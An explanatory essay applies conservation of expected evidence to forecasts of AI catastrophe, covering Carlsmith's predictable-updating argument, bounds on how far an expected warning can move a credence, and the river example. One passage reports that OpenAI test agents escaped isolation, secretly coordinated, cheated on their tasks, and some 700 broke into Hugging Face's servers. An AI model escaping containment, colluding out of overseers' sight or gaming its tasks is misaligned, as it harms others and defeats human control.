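# Conservation of Expected Evidence and Updating Before a Predictable AI Warning

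## What does it mean to update before a warning arrives?

In probability theory, conservation of expected evidence is the theorem that the probability a person gives to a claim today equals the average of the probabilities they might give it after learning more, each weighted by how likely they think they are to end up with it. The theorem applies to any claim, from the bias of a coin to the guilt of a defendant. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to the claim that misaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals their makers did not intend, will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

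In "Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed. A company releases a new model (GPT-4 was the recent case), people find it better than the last one, and many who had not worried about catastrophe become much more worried. Carlsmith was concerned about people who had expected all along that AI would soon get about this good, and who grew more worried anyway when it did. He argued that if they could see the model coming, most of the worry should have come with the forecast, and he thought he had probably made this mistake himself. He did not object to people growing more worried because the model surprised them, or because they learned something else they did not expect, such as that experts were quitting their jobs over the danger.

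Many people deliberately hold a looser version of the same attitude. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), which argues against waiting, describes a large group who find the existing arguments insufficient and want more evidence first. In AI governance, a "warning shot" is an event that might supply that evidence, often by causing harm short of an existential catastrophe. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a real incident is predicting their own future beliefs, and that prediction has to be consistent with what they believe now.

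### The terms, with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Let H be the hypothesis that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Let E be a warning, meaning an observable event that people treat as a sign of that risk. In this example, E is a serious incident within ten years that AI plainly caused. Suppose an observer imagines 1,000 futures that she considers equally likely and sorts them by whether H and E are true.

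| | Warning | No warning | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No catastrophe | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All futures | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Her credence in a claim is how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 100%. Catastrophe happens in 100 of the 1,000 futures, so her credence in H is 10% (P(H) = 0.10). Her credence that the warning will come is 26%.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. To find P(H|E), the probability of catastrophe given the warning, she looks only at the 260 futures that contain the warning. Catastrophe occurs in 80 of them, or about 31%. In general, P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

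Suppose the incident then happens. She rules out the 740 futures without it and divides all her confidence among the other 260 in the same proportions as before. Philosophers call this conditionalization. Most Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of degree, accept it as one of their two core norms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. The other is that credences, or degrees of belief, must obey the laws of probability. Her credence before the incident, 10%, is her prior, and her credence after it, 31%, is her posterior. If the ten years pass without an incident, her posterior is instead 20 out of 740, or about 2.7%.

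The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if H is true than if H is false, and it measures how strongly the warning bears on H. The warning comes in 80% of the catastrophic futures and 20% of the others, so the ratio is 4. Multiplying her prior odds by this ratio gives her posterior odds. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%, as before.

### Deriving the rule

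In every future the warning either happens or does not. The futures with a catastrophe therefore split into two groups, and their probabilities add up:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) is the same as P(H|E) × P(E), and likewise for the other term. Substituting gives

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The right side of the equation multiplies each of the observer's two possible posteriors by her probability of reaching it, then adds the results. The sum is her expected posterior, which equals her prior. With the table's figures, 26% of 31% is 8% and 74% of 2.7% is 2%, which add up to her prior of 10%.

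The same equation rearranges into a balance:

(P(H|E) − P(H)) × P(E) = (P(H) − P(H|not E)) × P(not E)

The possible rise in the observer's credence times its probability equals the possible fall times its probability. Her credence would rise about 21 points with probability 26% or fall about 7 points with probability 74%, and both products come to 5.4 points. If she thinks her credence could rise, she must also think it could fall, though the two changes need not be equally large or equally likely.

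The argument so far does not involve time. P(H|E) is what the observer thinks now, supposing that the warning comes. It is also a forecast of what she will think later only if she will learn whether the warning came and will conditionalize on what she learns. In *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) derive the equality of prior and expected posterior from the law of total probability, the general form of the splitting step above. They then point out that this law already assumes updating by Bayes' rule, the formula that turns a prior and a likelihood into a posterior. The algebra is undisputed, and most of the philosophical dispute about the rule concerns that assumption.

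Metodiev and colleagues illustrate this balance with an example of accumulating evidence. An analyst starts out evenly split between two hypotheses about a process that yields successes and failures. Under the first, the chance of success is exactly one half. Under the second, it could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally probable. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 50% to about 84%. A sixth success has a probability of about 20% of not occurring, in which case the figure would drop to 60%, and about 80% of occurring, in which case it would rise to 90%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 84%, the analyst's current figure. Metodiev and colleagues note that the result is the same whether the analyst looks ahead by one observation or by a hundred billion.

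*Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, explains the point by comparing what happens on average when a model is true with what happens when it is false. Suppose two rival models start out equally probable, and the data would on average raise the first model to 60% if it were true. The same data must then on average lower it to 40% if it were false, because the overall average has to stay at 50%. Someone can expect the evidence to favour whichever model is true and still have no reason to change their probabilities today, since they do not yet know which one that is.

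### The name and the older results

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), which gives the same short derivation and introduces it with a witch trial. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, attacked the courts in his 1631 book *Cautio Criminalis*. He wrote that they took a wicked life as proof that a woman was a witch, but also a virtuous one, since witches try to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt. According to German History in Documents and Images, Spee also observed that in common practice either a confession or a denial was enough to condemn.

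Someone who watched one trial would have heard only one of these inferences and might have found it plausible. Spee was confessor to many of the accused, so he could see all the inferences, and together they violate the balance equation. If a good life raises the probability of guilt, a bad life has to lower it. A court that raises its credence whatever it observes has an average posterior above its prior, which no set of probabilities allows. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the claim that an absence of sabotage proved that a Japanese-American fifth column existed. Anyone who accepts that claim has to count actual sabotage as evidence against a fifth column.

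Anyone who would take an alarming AI incident as a sign of danger has to count its absence, over a period when it could have happened, as some reassurance. They can't consistently say that a decade without one would tell us nothing.

The mathematics of conservation of expected evidence is much older than the name. Probability textbooks call it the law of total expectation, or of iterated expectations. In the study of random processes it is the martingale property. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value, and the credences of someone who updates by Bayes' rule form one. Metodiev and colleagues trace work on martingales through Paul Lévy and Jean Ville in the 1930s to Joseph Doob, who in 1971 described learning as a fair game that man plays with nature. Statisticians usually cite Michael Goldstein's "The prevision of a prevision"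 (1983), on the expected value of one's own later expectations. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "Belief and the will" (1984) is the usual source for the reflection principle, under which present credence should match the credence one expects to hold later. Economists call the condition Bayes plausibility, a term Liang (2022) teaches alongside the martingale one in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*.

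### Carlsmith's GPT-6 example

Carlsmith's illustration uses GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a name for some future model. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. If it is, their credence in catastrophe will be 50%. If it isn't, their credence will be 10%. Their credence today should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 40% + 2% = 42%

This person will probably become more worried when GPT-6 comes out, and can say so in advance without inconsistency. There is an 80% chance that their estimate of the risk rises by 8 points and a 20% chance that it falls by 32. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 6.4 points, so they cancel out.

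Updating now, for this person, means holding 42%, even though they will most likely hold 50% after the release. They will reach 50% only if the model turns out scary smart, and there is a one-in-five chance that it won't. Someone who went to 50% early while keeping the other figures would make the complacent person's mistake in the other direction, because their expected posterior would be 8 points below their present credence.

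The release itself can add only those 8 points because the implied likelihood ratio is small. On these numbers, a scary-smart GPT-6 has a probability of about 95% if catastrophe is coming and about 69% if it is not, a ratio of only 1.4. A warning that someone was already certain they would see would add nothing. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* includes this among its conditions for an effective warning: the audience must not have fully predicted the event. It also requires that the event be likely. The two conditions are compatible because the analysts judge how likely the event is, while the audience must not have fully predicted it.

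Carlsmith was troubled by the case of a person who gives much lower numbers today. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% when asked in the abstract. When pressed to break it down, they say 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if not, which averages to 18% with the same 80% forecast. Then the model arrives, and their estimate rises to 50%. They had averaged correctly but misjudged how they would react. Carlsmith attributes this mistake to gut feeling, which doesn't respond while the model is far away.

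Suppose this person learns in advance that their credence would rise to 50% if GPT-6 turned out to be scary-smart. That figure is inconsistent with holding both a credence of 18% today and an 80% probability of a scary-smart GPT-6, and the equation does not determine which of the three to change. They could raise today's credence to 42%. They could decide that 50% would be an overreaction, and resolve to stay near 20%. Or they could doubt the forecast, though to keep both 18% and 50% they would have to cut their probability of a scary-smart GPT-6 from 80% to 20%. "Update now" is the right advice for someone who trusts both the forecast and the later reaction. Anyone else needs an argument for choosing it over the other two options.

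### The argument in steps

Put generally, the case for updating before a predictable warning runs as follows.

1. A person's credence in catastrophe today equals the average of their credence given the warning and their credence given no warning, weighted by how likely they think the warning is.
2. The person will find out whether the warning happens, and will then adopt whichever of those two credences applies.
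3. So their credence today equals the average of the credences they expect to hold afterwards.
4. They think the warning likely, and they can tell that it would leave them far more worried than they are.
5. They do not expect the absence of the warning to reassure them enough to make up the difference.
6. So their credence today is below the average in step 3, and their beliefs do not fit together.
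7. If they stand by their forecast of the warning, and by the judgement they would reach on seeing it, they should raise their credence in catastrophe to that average now.

Steps 4 and 5 are claims about particular people, and they will be false of many. The argument does not apply to someone who thinks a serious incident is unlikely, who would be unmoved by one, or who expects to be much calmer if the next few models disappoint.

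The argument has four difficulties even for the people it applies to. First, if reassuring evidence can only arrive late, someone may think it likely that they will grow steadily more worried for years while their credences satisfy conservation of expected evidence at every point, so a predicted rise in worry does not by itself establish the shortfall in step 6. Second, step 7 has people defer to the credence they would hold after the warning, and they have reason not to if they expect to be panicking or following the crowd. Third, step 1 describes someone whose credences already fit together, but a reasoner with finite time and memory has not drawn every consequence of what they know, and may learn something from a warning merely because it makes them think. Fourth, the derivation requires the warning to be on the list of possibilities with a probability attached, and a person who has never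 conceived of an event has given it no probability at all, rather than a low one.

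## How much can an expected warning change a belief?

The argument for updating early concerns people who expect a warning and also expect it to leave them far more worried. Each of those expectations limits the other, and the limit takes one line to derive. Every future that contains both the catastrophe and the warning is also a future that contains the catastrophe, so P(H and E) cannot be larger than P(H). Dividing both by P(E) gives

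P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

After a warning, a person's credence in a claim can be at most their earlier credence divided by the probability they gave to the warning. A warning they thought 50% likely can at most double their credence, and one they thought 90% likely can raise it by at most a ninth of its earlier value.

Suppose an observer gives catastrophe a 5% chance and a serious AI incident a 90% chance, and thinks such an incident would come before 98% of catastrophes. (These numbers are again invented.) Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 contain a catastrophe, 49 of those also contain an incident, and 900 contain an incident in total. If the incident happens, her credence in catastrophe becomes 49 out of 900, or about 5.4%, just under the limit of 5.6%. If it never happens, her credence becomes 1 out of 100, or 1%. The incident would raise her credence by less than half a percentage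 point, while its absence would lower it by four.

An incident would change her belief only slightly because she thinks one is nearly as likely if there is no catastrophe. She is almost certain that an incident would come before a catastrophe, but 851 of the 950 safe futures (about 90%) also contain one.

### Working backwards from the reaction

The inequality also limits how strongly someone can have expected a warning. If the warning raises their credence in a catastrophe from 5% to 30%, they can have given it a probability of at most 5/30, or one in six. If they thought that only 60% of catastrophes would come after such a warning, the figure drops to one in ten. Someone who claims to have been 90% sure of the warning should have had a credence of at least 27% before it came, because 90% of 30% is 27%. This is true even if the absence of a warning would have reassured them completely.

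Carlsmith found a mistake of this kind in his own work. In a report on AI risk, he had estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced, agentic AI would exist by then. The catastrophe he had in mind requires such systems, and in that case the inequality becomes an equality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) notes. His two numbers committed him to a credence of 5/65, or about 8%, once the systems existed. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% credence implied. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

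The same check works on conditions unrelated to incidents. Carlsmith imagines someone who keeps their probability of catastrophe below one in a thousand because the case for it lacks a paper in *Nature* or something equivalent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a paper within five or ten years, and it would raise this person's probability above 1%. That possibility alone contributes more than one in a thousand to their probability today, so their current estimate is too low.

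### Is expected evidence weak evidence?

Whether expected evidence is weak depends on how one measures its strength. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky comes close to calling it weak when he writes that "a strong probability of seeing weak evidence in one direction" must balance a small probability of strong evidence in the other.

Suppose someone is 90% sure that a catastrophe is coming, and an infallible oracle will announce tomorrow whether it is. They expect bad news with 90% probability, and hearing it would raise their credence only from 90% to 100%. Yet this expected news would be the strongest possible evidence as measured by the likelihood ratio, which is infinite because the oracle would never announce a catastrophe that wasn't coming.

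The other measure is the probability ratio, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the relevance quotient. It is the number by which a person multiplies their old credence to get the new one:

probability ratio = P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E)

Since P(E|H) is at most 1, the probability ratio is at most 1/P(E) for any H. The likelihood ratio, P(E|H)/P(E|not H), has no such limit. The table shows both ratios for a warning that a person expects with 90% probability and that would certainly come if H were true.

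| Credence before | Credence after | Probability ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6% | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 55.6% | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 1.11 | 2 |
| 89% | 98.9% | 1.11 | 11 |
| 90% | 100% | 1.11 | infinite |

The two measures differ by a single factor:

likelihood ratio = probability ratio × P(not H) / P(not H|E)

If H is improbable both before and after the warning, P(not H) and P(not H|E) are both close to 1, so the factor is too. This is why the measures agree in the top row. Because H accounts for very few of the futures that contain the warning, almost all of a likely warning's probability must come from futures in which H is false. The warning is common in those futures too, so it cannot distinguish them from futures in which H is true. For someone who puts H at 80% or 90%, futures without a catastrophe are few enough that a likely warning may be rare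 or absent in them.

The case for updating early needs the probability ratio because the question is how far a credence can move from its current value, and conservation of expected evidence is a rule about averages of credences. The biostatistician Richard Royall objected that this ratio depends on each person's prior, which is "generally unknown and/or personal", while two people with different priors can agree on a likelihood ratio. His objection is reasonable when the aim is to report an experiment, but here the aim is to check whether one person's forecast of a warning fits their own reaction to it, so their personal probabilities are the ones to check.

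A version of the slogan is true. If a hypothesis predicts two events equally well, the less expected one raises its probability more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, even if every heart attack came with both severe chest pain and shortness of breath, chest pain would be much better evidence of a heart attack because it is much less common. The condition about equal prediction matters because many improbable events, such as a particular set of lottery numbers, have no bearing on AI.

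### The 1/x rule

Carlsmith also gives a limit that applies to any evidence, not just a single warning picked out in advance. People should give at most a 1/x chance to their credence ever growing x-fold, so at most 50% to its doubling and 10% to its growing tenfold.

For one fixed future date, the rule follows from Markov's inequality. Aaronson, in *How to upper-bound the probability of something bad*, describes the inequality as saying that a quantity that is never negative exceeds its average by a factor of k at most 1/k of the time. Let p be a person's credence now, and let q be the probability that it will be at least x times p on that date. The futures in which that happens contribute at least q × xp to the average of the person's possible credences, and the other futures contribute at least zero. By conservation of expected evidence the average is p, so q × xp is at most p, and q is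 at most 1/x.

Someone at 5% therefore has at most a one-in-six chance of being at 30% on that date, the same figure as before. The chance is that high only if their credence would otherwise drop to zero. If the most reassuring news they can imagine would still leave them at 4%, they can give reaching 30% at most a one-in-26 chance. People who say that nothing in the next few years could reassure them much are also committed to thinking they are very unlikely to become much more worried.

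Markov's inequality limits a belief only at the chosen date, and a person might reach 30% next year and be back at 5% by then. Ville's inequality, which Ramdas's *Proof of Ville's inequality* dates to 1939, limits the chance of ever reaching a given level. *Markov bound for super-martingales* illustrates it with a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets half her money on a fair coin. However long she plays, the chance that she ever reaches $10 is at most one in ten.

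To prove this for credences, suppose the observer writes down her credence the first time it reaches x times its present level, p, or on some distant final date if it hasn't reached that level by then. Her credences form a martingale, so the number she writes down still averages p. By Markov's inequality, it has at most a 1/x chance of being x times p or more, which happens exactly when her credence reaches that level by the final date. The final date can be as distant as one likes, so the same limit applies to the chance that her credence ever reaches that level.

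Ramdas also shows that the limit is loose when credence tends to jump well past the level instead of just touching it, because the chance of reaching the level is then proportionally smaller. Suppose the observer at 5% will eventually learn the truth. If the evidence arrives in tiny steps, she has a 50% chance of reaching 10%. If it arrives all at once, she goes straight to 0% or 100%, so her chance of ever being at 10% or more is only 5%.

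Carlsmith applied the rule to a sceptic, the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. (Thorstad later called that figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all.) Someone with that estimate should give at most a one-in-10,000 chance to ever going above 0.2%. If GPT-6 impresses them and they start to feel that the risk is at least 1%, they should have given this less than a one-in-50,000 chance beforehand. If a good model is what moved them, they must have thought a model that good was about equally unlikely. But many sceptics about catastrophe expect AI to improve quickly. Someone who gave a model this good a better-than-even chance should still put the risk below one in 2.5 million after seeing it.

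A similar limit applies to losing confidence. Pruss (2016), in *Being Sure and Being Confident That You Won’t Lose Confidence*, proves that if a person's credence in something is r, the chance that it ever drops below a lower level α is at most (1 − r)/(1 − α). Someone who is 95% confident that there will be no catastrophe has at most a one-in-six chance of ever dropping below 70%. Pruss uses this to distinguish being confident from being sure, which means being confident that one won't lose one's confidence. If being confident takes 99%, being sure takes 99.99%. By that standard, someone who wants to be 99% confident of never putting the chance of catastrophe above 1% should put it at one in 10,000 or lower today. Carlsmith makes the same point about people who are nearly certain of doom. Anyone at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

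Together, the two limits also make it unlikely that a credence will swing back and forth many times. Someone at 20% has at most a two-in-three chance of ever reaching 30%, and someone at 30% has at most a seven-in-eight chance of ever returning to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is at most about half a percent. Carlsmith says his worry goes up and down from day to day, and he suspects this may be because he can hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time.

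All of these limits apply to what a person should expect beforehand. Someone whose credence has grown twentyfold may be in the unlucky one case in twenty, or may have started with a bad number. Carlsmith thinks people in the second position should admit the mistake and move to the better number. He also warns against applying the rule to figures that people make up on request. In his example, a questioner pressures someone into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40, and the questioner accuses them of a ten-billion-fold update, even though neither number was a considered credence.

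### What the forecast left out

The limit P(H)/P(E) depends on what E includes. A person who expects "a serious incident" will still learn from it how soon it came, how bad it was and how it worked. E is everything they learn, and they may have given that combination a small probability.

The observer with the 5% prior can divide her 900 futures with an incident into 200 where it is severe and 700 where it is mild. Suppose 29 of the 49 catastrophes fall in the severe group and 20 in the mild one. A severe incident then raises her estimate from 5% to 14.5%, and a mild one lowers it to about 2.9%. So even though she was 90% sure an incident would happen, it can still nearly triple her estimate. But the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each kind of incident is, must equal the 5.4% she initially assigned to catastrophe given any incident. If some kinds would raise her estimate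 above 5.4%, others must leave it below, and she should be able to say beforehand which ones.

The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far details can differ from a forecast. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, reports that the research group Epoch AI had already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks.

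Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, at first wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had started several others. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had found a way to communicate and formed teams to cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them took part in the attack. It would be consistent for someone who had confidently forecast the hacking ability to update little on the break-in and a great deal on the cooperation.

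Surprise alone is not a reason to update. Any event is improbable if described in enough detail, and most of the details (the name of the company, the day of the week) are as likely with a catastrophe to come as without one, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. The cooperation between agents should raise someone's credence in catastrophe only if they think it more likely in futures where misaligned AI goes on to cause one. The possible increase also depends on what they believed before. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that agents like these are "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely". Someone who was already 95% sure of that could gain at most five percentage points from the incident.

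### Should people learn from dramatic events?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued for a much broader version of this caution in "Against Learning From Dramatic Events" (2024). He thinks people should rarely change their minds much over one event, however terrible. His opening example is whether COVID escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone evenly split between the theory that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades and the theory that they do so in 10%. This person's forecast for the next decade is about 21%. If COVID turns out to have been a leak, the forecast rises to 27.5%, and if not, it falls to 20%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20%, so COVID's origin shouldn't matter much.

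The P(H)/P(E) limit covers some of his other cases. He guesses that in a community of 10,000 people, about 1,000 have sexually harassed someone. If so, a news story about one of them should change nobody's opinion of the community, because everybody should already have been certain that there was at least one. He also thinks large reactions to single events do harm. He belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and reasoning. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, people told the movement to call out deceptive executives early and to want strong company boards. After OpenAI's board failed in its attempt to remove Sam Altman, people told it the opposite on both points.

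In a contrasting example, Alexander expects terrorists to set off a nuclear weapon in a city once every century or two. If it happened tomorrow, he would like to think he wouldn't change any of his beliefs and would recommend the same amount of preparation as the day before. He makes an exception for the possibility that the same group is still at large with more weapons.

The P(H)/P(E) limit does not support Alexander here, because it would let an event with a chance of less than 1% in any given year multiply some credence a hundredfold. He can stay calm only because he treats the rate as already known. Someone evenly split between a rate of one attack in 100 years and one in 1,000 would forecast about one in 180 years. If an attack came within the next year, they would favour the higher rate ten to one, and their forecast would rise to about one in 110 years. That increase may not justify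 a new government department, but it is more than nothing, and it follows from the same method he uses for lab leaks.

Alexander lists exceptions to his own rule:

- People still have to respond to the event itself, as with sending aid after a hurricane.
- A dramatic event can remind them to add years of neglected data to an old model.
- It can reveal a flaw in the model, such as a new group of attackers with new methods.
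- Some events seemed so unlikely that even one calls for a big change of mind.
- Some things do not happen at a steady rate at all, and one case shows how they work. If someone's spouse cheats at the first opportunity, they should not put it down to chance.

He writes the most about how dramatic events help people act together when they already agree, but this concerns action more than belief.

Several of these exceptions fit AI incidents better than the rule does. The rule works best for events with a long record, and Alexander himself relies on there having been more than a hundred mass shootings. The economist Bryan Caplan goes further in *Against Recent Events*, arguing that almost no recent event shows anything next to the whole of human history. But human history contains very little about advanced AI agents, so the evidence that is supposed to outweigh a new incident mostly doesn't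 exist. An AI system that breaks out the first time it gets a real chance is closer to the unfaithful spouse than to one more mass shooting. A dramatic event can also change how often such events happen, since other terrorists may copy a successful attack and AI companies may fix whatever went wrong.

Readers of the essay also objected that a confirmed laboratory leak would rightly shock people who had never thought about the subject. Virologists may have had a considered estimate of how often viruses escape from laboratories, but many other people had none, or vaguely assumed that scientists would be more careful. The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. Suppose two observers both put catastrophe at 5% and think an incident would come before 98% of catastrophes, but one gives the incident a 90% chance and the other only 10%. An incident raises the first observer's credence in catastrophe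 to 5.4% and the second's to 49%. Both have updated correctly, but they disagree about how often incidents happen when AI is safe. The second observer had assumed it was about one time in twenty.

If she then learns that the specialists had expected an incident, and that many of them don't see it as a sign of catastrophe, she has reason to believe that incidents are common in safe futures too, and much of her alarm should subside. If the specialists expected it and were already very worried, their worry is also evidence, and her alarm may stay the same or grow. People who have followed AI closely enough to say which incident would convince them don't have the outsider's excuse, because they have already thought about the incident and can estimate how likely it is.

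## Can a rational person foresee becoming more worried, or less?

A rational person can foresee that they will probably become more worried, or less. Conservation of expected evidence requires only that the average of their possible future credences, weighted by probability, equal their current credence. A likely small rise can therefore balance an unlikely large fall, as in Carlsmith's GPT-6 example.

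The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives an extreme case in which someone mostly believes a universal law that a single counterexample would refute. To use invented figures, suppose she is 90% confident in the law and thinks that, if it were false, she would have a 50% chance of meeting a counterexample within a year. There is then a 5% chance that her confidence will fall to zero by the end of the year and a 95% chance that it will rise to about 94.7%. The expected fall and the expected rise are both 4.5 percentage points. Demski concludes that she can be as sure that her belief will strengthen as she is of the law itself.

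### Why good forecasts drift

A rational person can sometimes guess the direction of their next change of mind, because the rule requires only that the possible changes, weighted by probability, average zero. In a public Facebook post, Yudkowsky wrote that slightly better Bayesians watch others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" so that their own lives can be "a random epistemic walk". Taken literally, this asks for too much, because each step in an ordinary random walk is as likely to go up as down. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's 2007 essay does not make this mistake.

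Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replied that forecasters who go from 60% to 63% to 69% to 72% may be doing nothing wrong. A share that will probably gain a little, but might collapse, can already be at the right price, because the price also reflects how far the share might move each way. People who distrust the forecasters' pattern often miss this when they compare it to a share price and argue that traders would already have bid up a share they knew would probably rise.

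Lewis's main example is the 2022 French presidential election. That January, the forecasting site Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election. A forecaster who agrees presumably does so because most of what she knows favours him, so she should expect the next thing she learns to favour him too. Lewis supposes that good news for Macron would take her to 63% and bad news to 54%. These average to her current 60% if she gives good news a two-in-three chance. She should still update when good news comes, because she expected it but wasn't certain of it. If good news keeps coming, her forecasts will climb steadily.

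The same reasoning applies to most forecasts. Someone who is 60% confident of a claim, and who will eventually learn the truth, has a 60% chance of ending at 100% and a 40% chance of ending at zero. Partial evidence is also more likely to raise their confidence than lower it, though often only slightly. If they are 60% confident that Macron will win, and each piece of news points to the true winner 60% of the time, the next piece has a 52% chance of favouring Macron. The imbalance grows as the news becomes more reliable and as the forecaster's credence moves away from 50%.

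Lewis also warns that people can be overconfident even when the crowd seems to keep coming round to their view. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, one overconfident forecaster gives 99%, and nine of the events happen. In nine cases out of ten the crowd will have moved towards the lone forecaster, who will look far-sighted. But the lone forecaster has a worse Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180. People who worried about AI early have seen many others move towards them. They would have seen this with either good judgement or overconfidence while the evidence favoured their view.

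### The river

If credences tend to drift towards what a person already thinks likely, someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried. Carlsmith lists developments that might reassure such a person, such as a slump in AI progress or better methods for seeing how models work inside. He compares the sceptic to a scientist who doesn't believe in God and expects to die a slightly firmer atheist, since each day without a miracle is slight evidence against God. When Carlsmith put the risk at 5%, perhaps he should have thought he was already near the highest level of worry he would ever endorse, but he doubts he would have said so if asked.

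He also describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A man in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, he will see a sign a mile ahead that says so. He gives any waterfall a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him, so his credence that he will die is 80% of 10%, or 8%. After a mile, there is an 80% chance that he will have seen no sign and his credence will be 10%, and a 20% chance that he will have seen the sign and his credence will be zero. The expected rise (80% of 2 points) and the expected fall (20% of 8 points) are both 1.6 points.

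So he can predict that he will become more worried about something he thinks probably won't happen. He can also predict that the worry will pass, because at the end of the second mile there is a 90% chance that the waterfall is small. Grace's other example is a car trip that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. The traveller's credence in having an accident that day should rise gradually as the departure time approaches and the trip is still on, then fall during the drive as the remaining distance shrinks.

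The river is an exception because the man learns whether there is a waterfall long before he can learn how big it is. If a big waterfall made a roar that he could hear from a mile away, there would be a 92% chance that he already knew he was safe by the time he reached the spot where the sign would be.

Some views about AI have the same structure. Suppose someone thinks that advanced AI will probably be developed by 2070, that it would carry a small risk of catastrophe, and that nobody will be able to tell until late whether the risk is real. As the years pass without any sign that progress has stopped, this person should become more worried. The table shows by how much if they put the risk at 10% with advanced AI and zero without it.

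| Chance that advanced AI is coming | Credence in catastrophe now | Credence once it is certain to come | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 80% | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
| 95% | 9.5% | 10% | 0.5 points |

The more confidently people expect advanced AI, the less its approach can add to their worry. The rise may also be spread over a long time. Someone who starts at 8% might face five moments, years apart, at which progress could turn out to have stalled, each with about a 4% chance. If it never stalls, their credence rises from 8% to 8.4%, 8.7%, 9.1%, 9.6% and finally 10%. They have become more worried five times in a row, as they could have predicted, by a total of two percentage points.

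If the same person reaches 50% when the AI arrives, the river cannot explain the other 40 points. By the 1/x rule, they should have put the chance of ever being that worried at 16% or less. Either something about the AI surprised them, or, when they earlier estimated 10%, they misjudged how they would react to it.

Carlsmith is unsure how closely AI resembles the river. Some people who expect catastrophe say everything will look fine until shortly before the end. He thinks this is a real possibility for some kinds of risk, but he expects there to be clues and thinks people should search for them.

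### Quiet years

The simplest foreseeable decline in worry comes from a question with a deadline. Suppose an observer thinks serious AI incidents have a hazard rate of 2% a year, meaning that each year there is a 2% chance of one if none has happened already. She asks whether there will be one in the next 25 years. The chance of no incident is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so her credence in an incident is about 40%.

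| Quiet years so far | Years left | Chance of an incident before the deadline | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 39.7% | 2% |
| 1 | 24 | 38.4% | 2% |
| 10 | 15 | 26.1% | 2% |
| 20 | 5 | 9.6% | 2% |

In the first year there is a 2% chance that her credence rises about 60 points, to 100%, and a 98% chance that it falls 1.2 points. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are each about 1.2 points, so they cancel out. Lewis compares the gradual decline to the way a financial option loses value as it nears expiry. He adds that a forecaster who tried to get ahead of the decline by going straight to zero would be overconfident.

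The last column does not change, because this observer was sure of the 2% rate and has learned nothing about it. If she asked each year about the following 25 years, her answer would stay at 39.7%. A forecast on a question with a deadline may fall only because less time remains, so the fall alone does not show that the danger is receding.

Quiet years lower a person's estimate of the danger itself if they are more likely under a less dangerous theory than under a more dangerous one. The observer in the opening example gave catastrophe a 10% chance, and expected a warning within ten years in 80% of catastrophic futures and 20% of the others. If the hazard is constant within each kind of future, the chance of a warning is about 15% a year if a catastrophe is coming and 2% a year if not. Her credence in catastrophe then falls to 8.8% after one quiet year, 5.3% after five, and 2.7% after ten.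 She can predict on the first day that her credence will probably fall this way.

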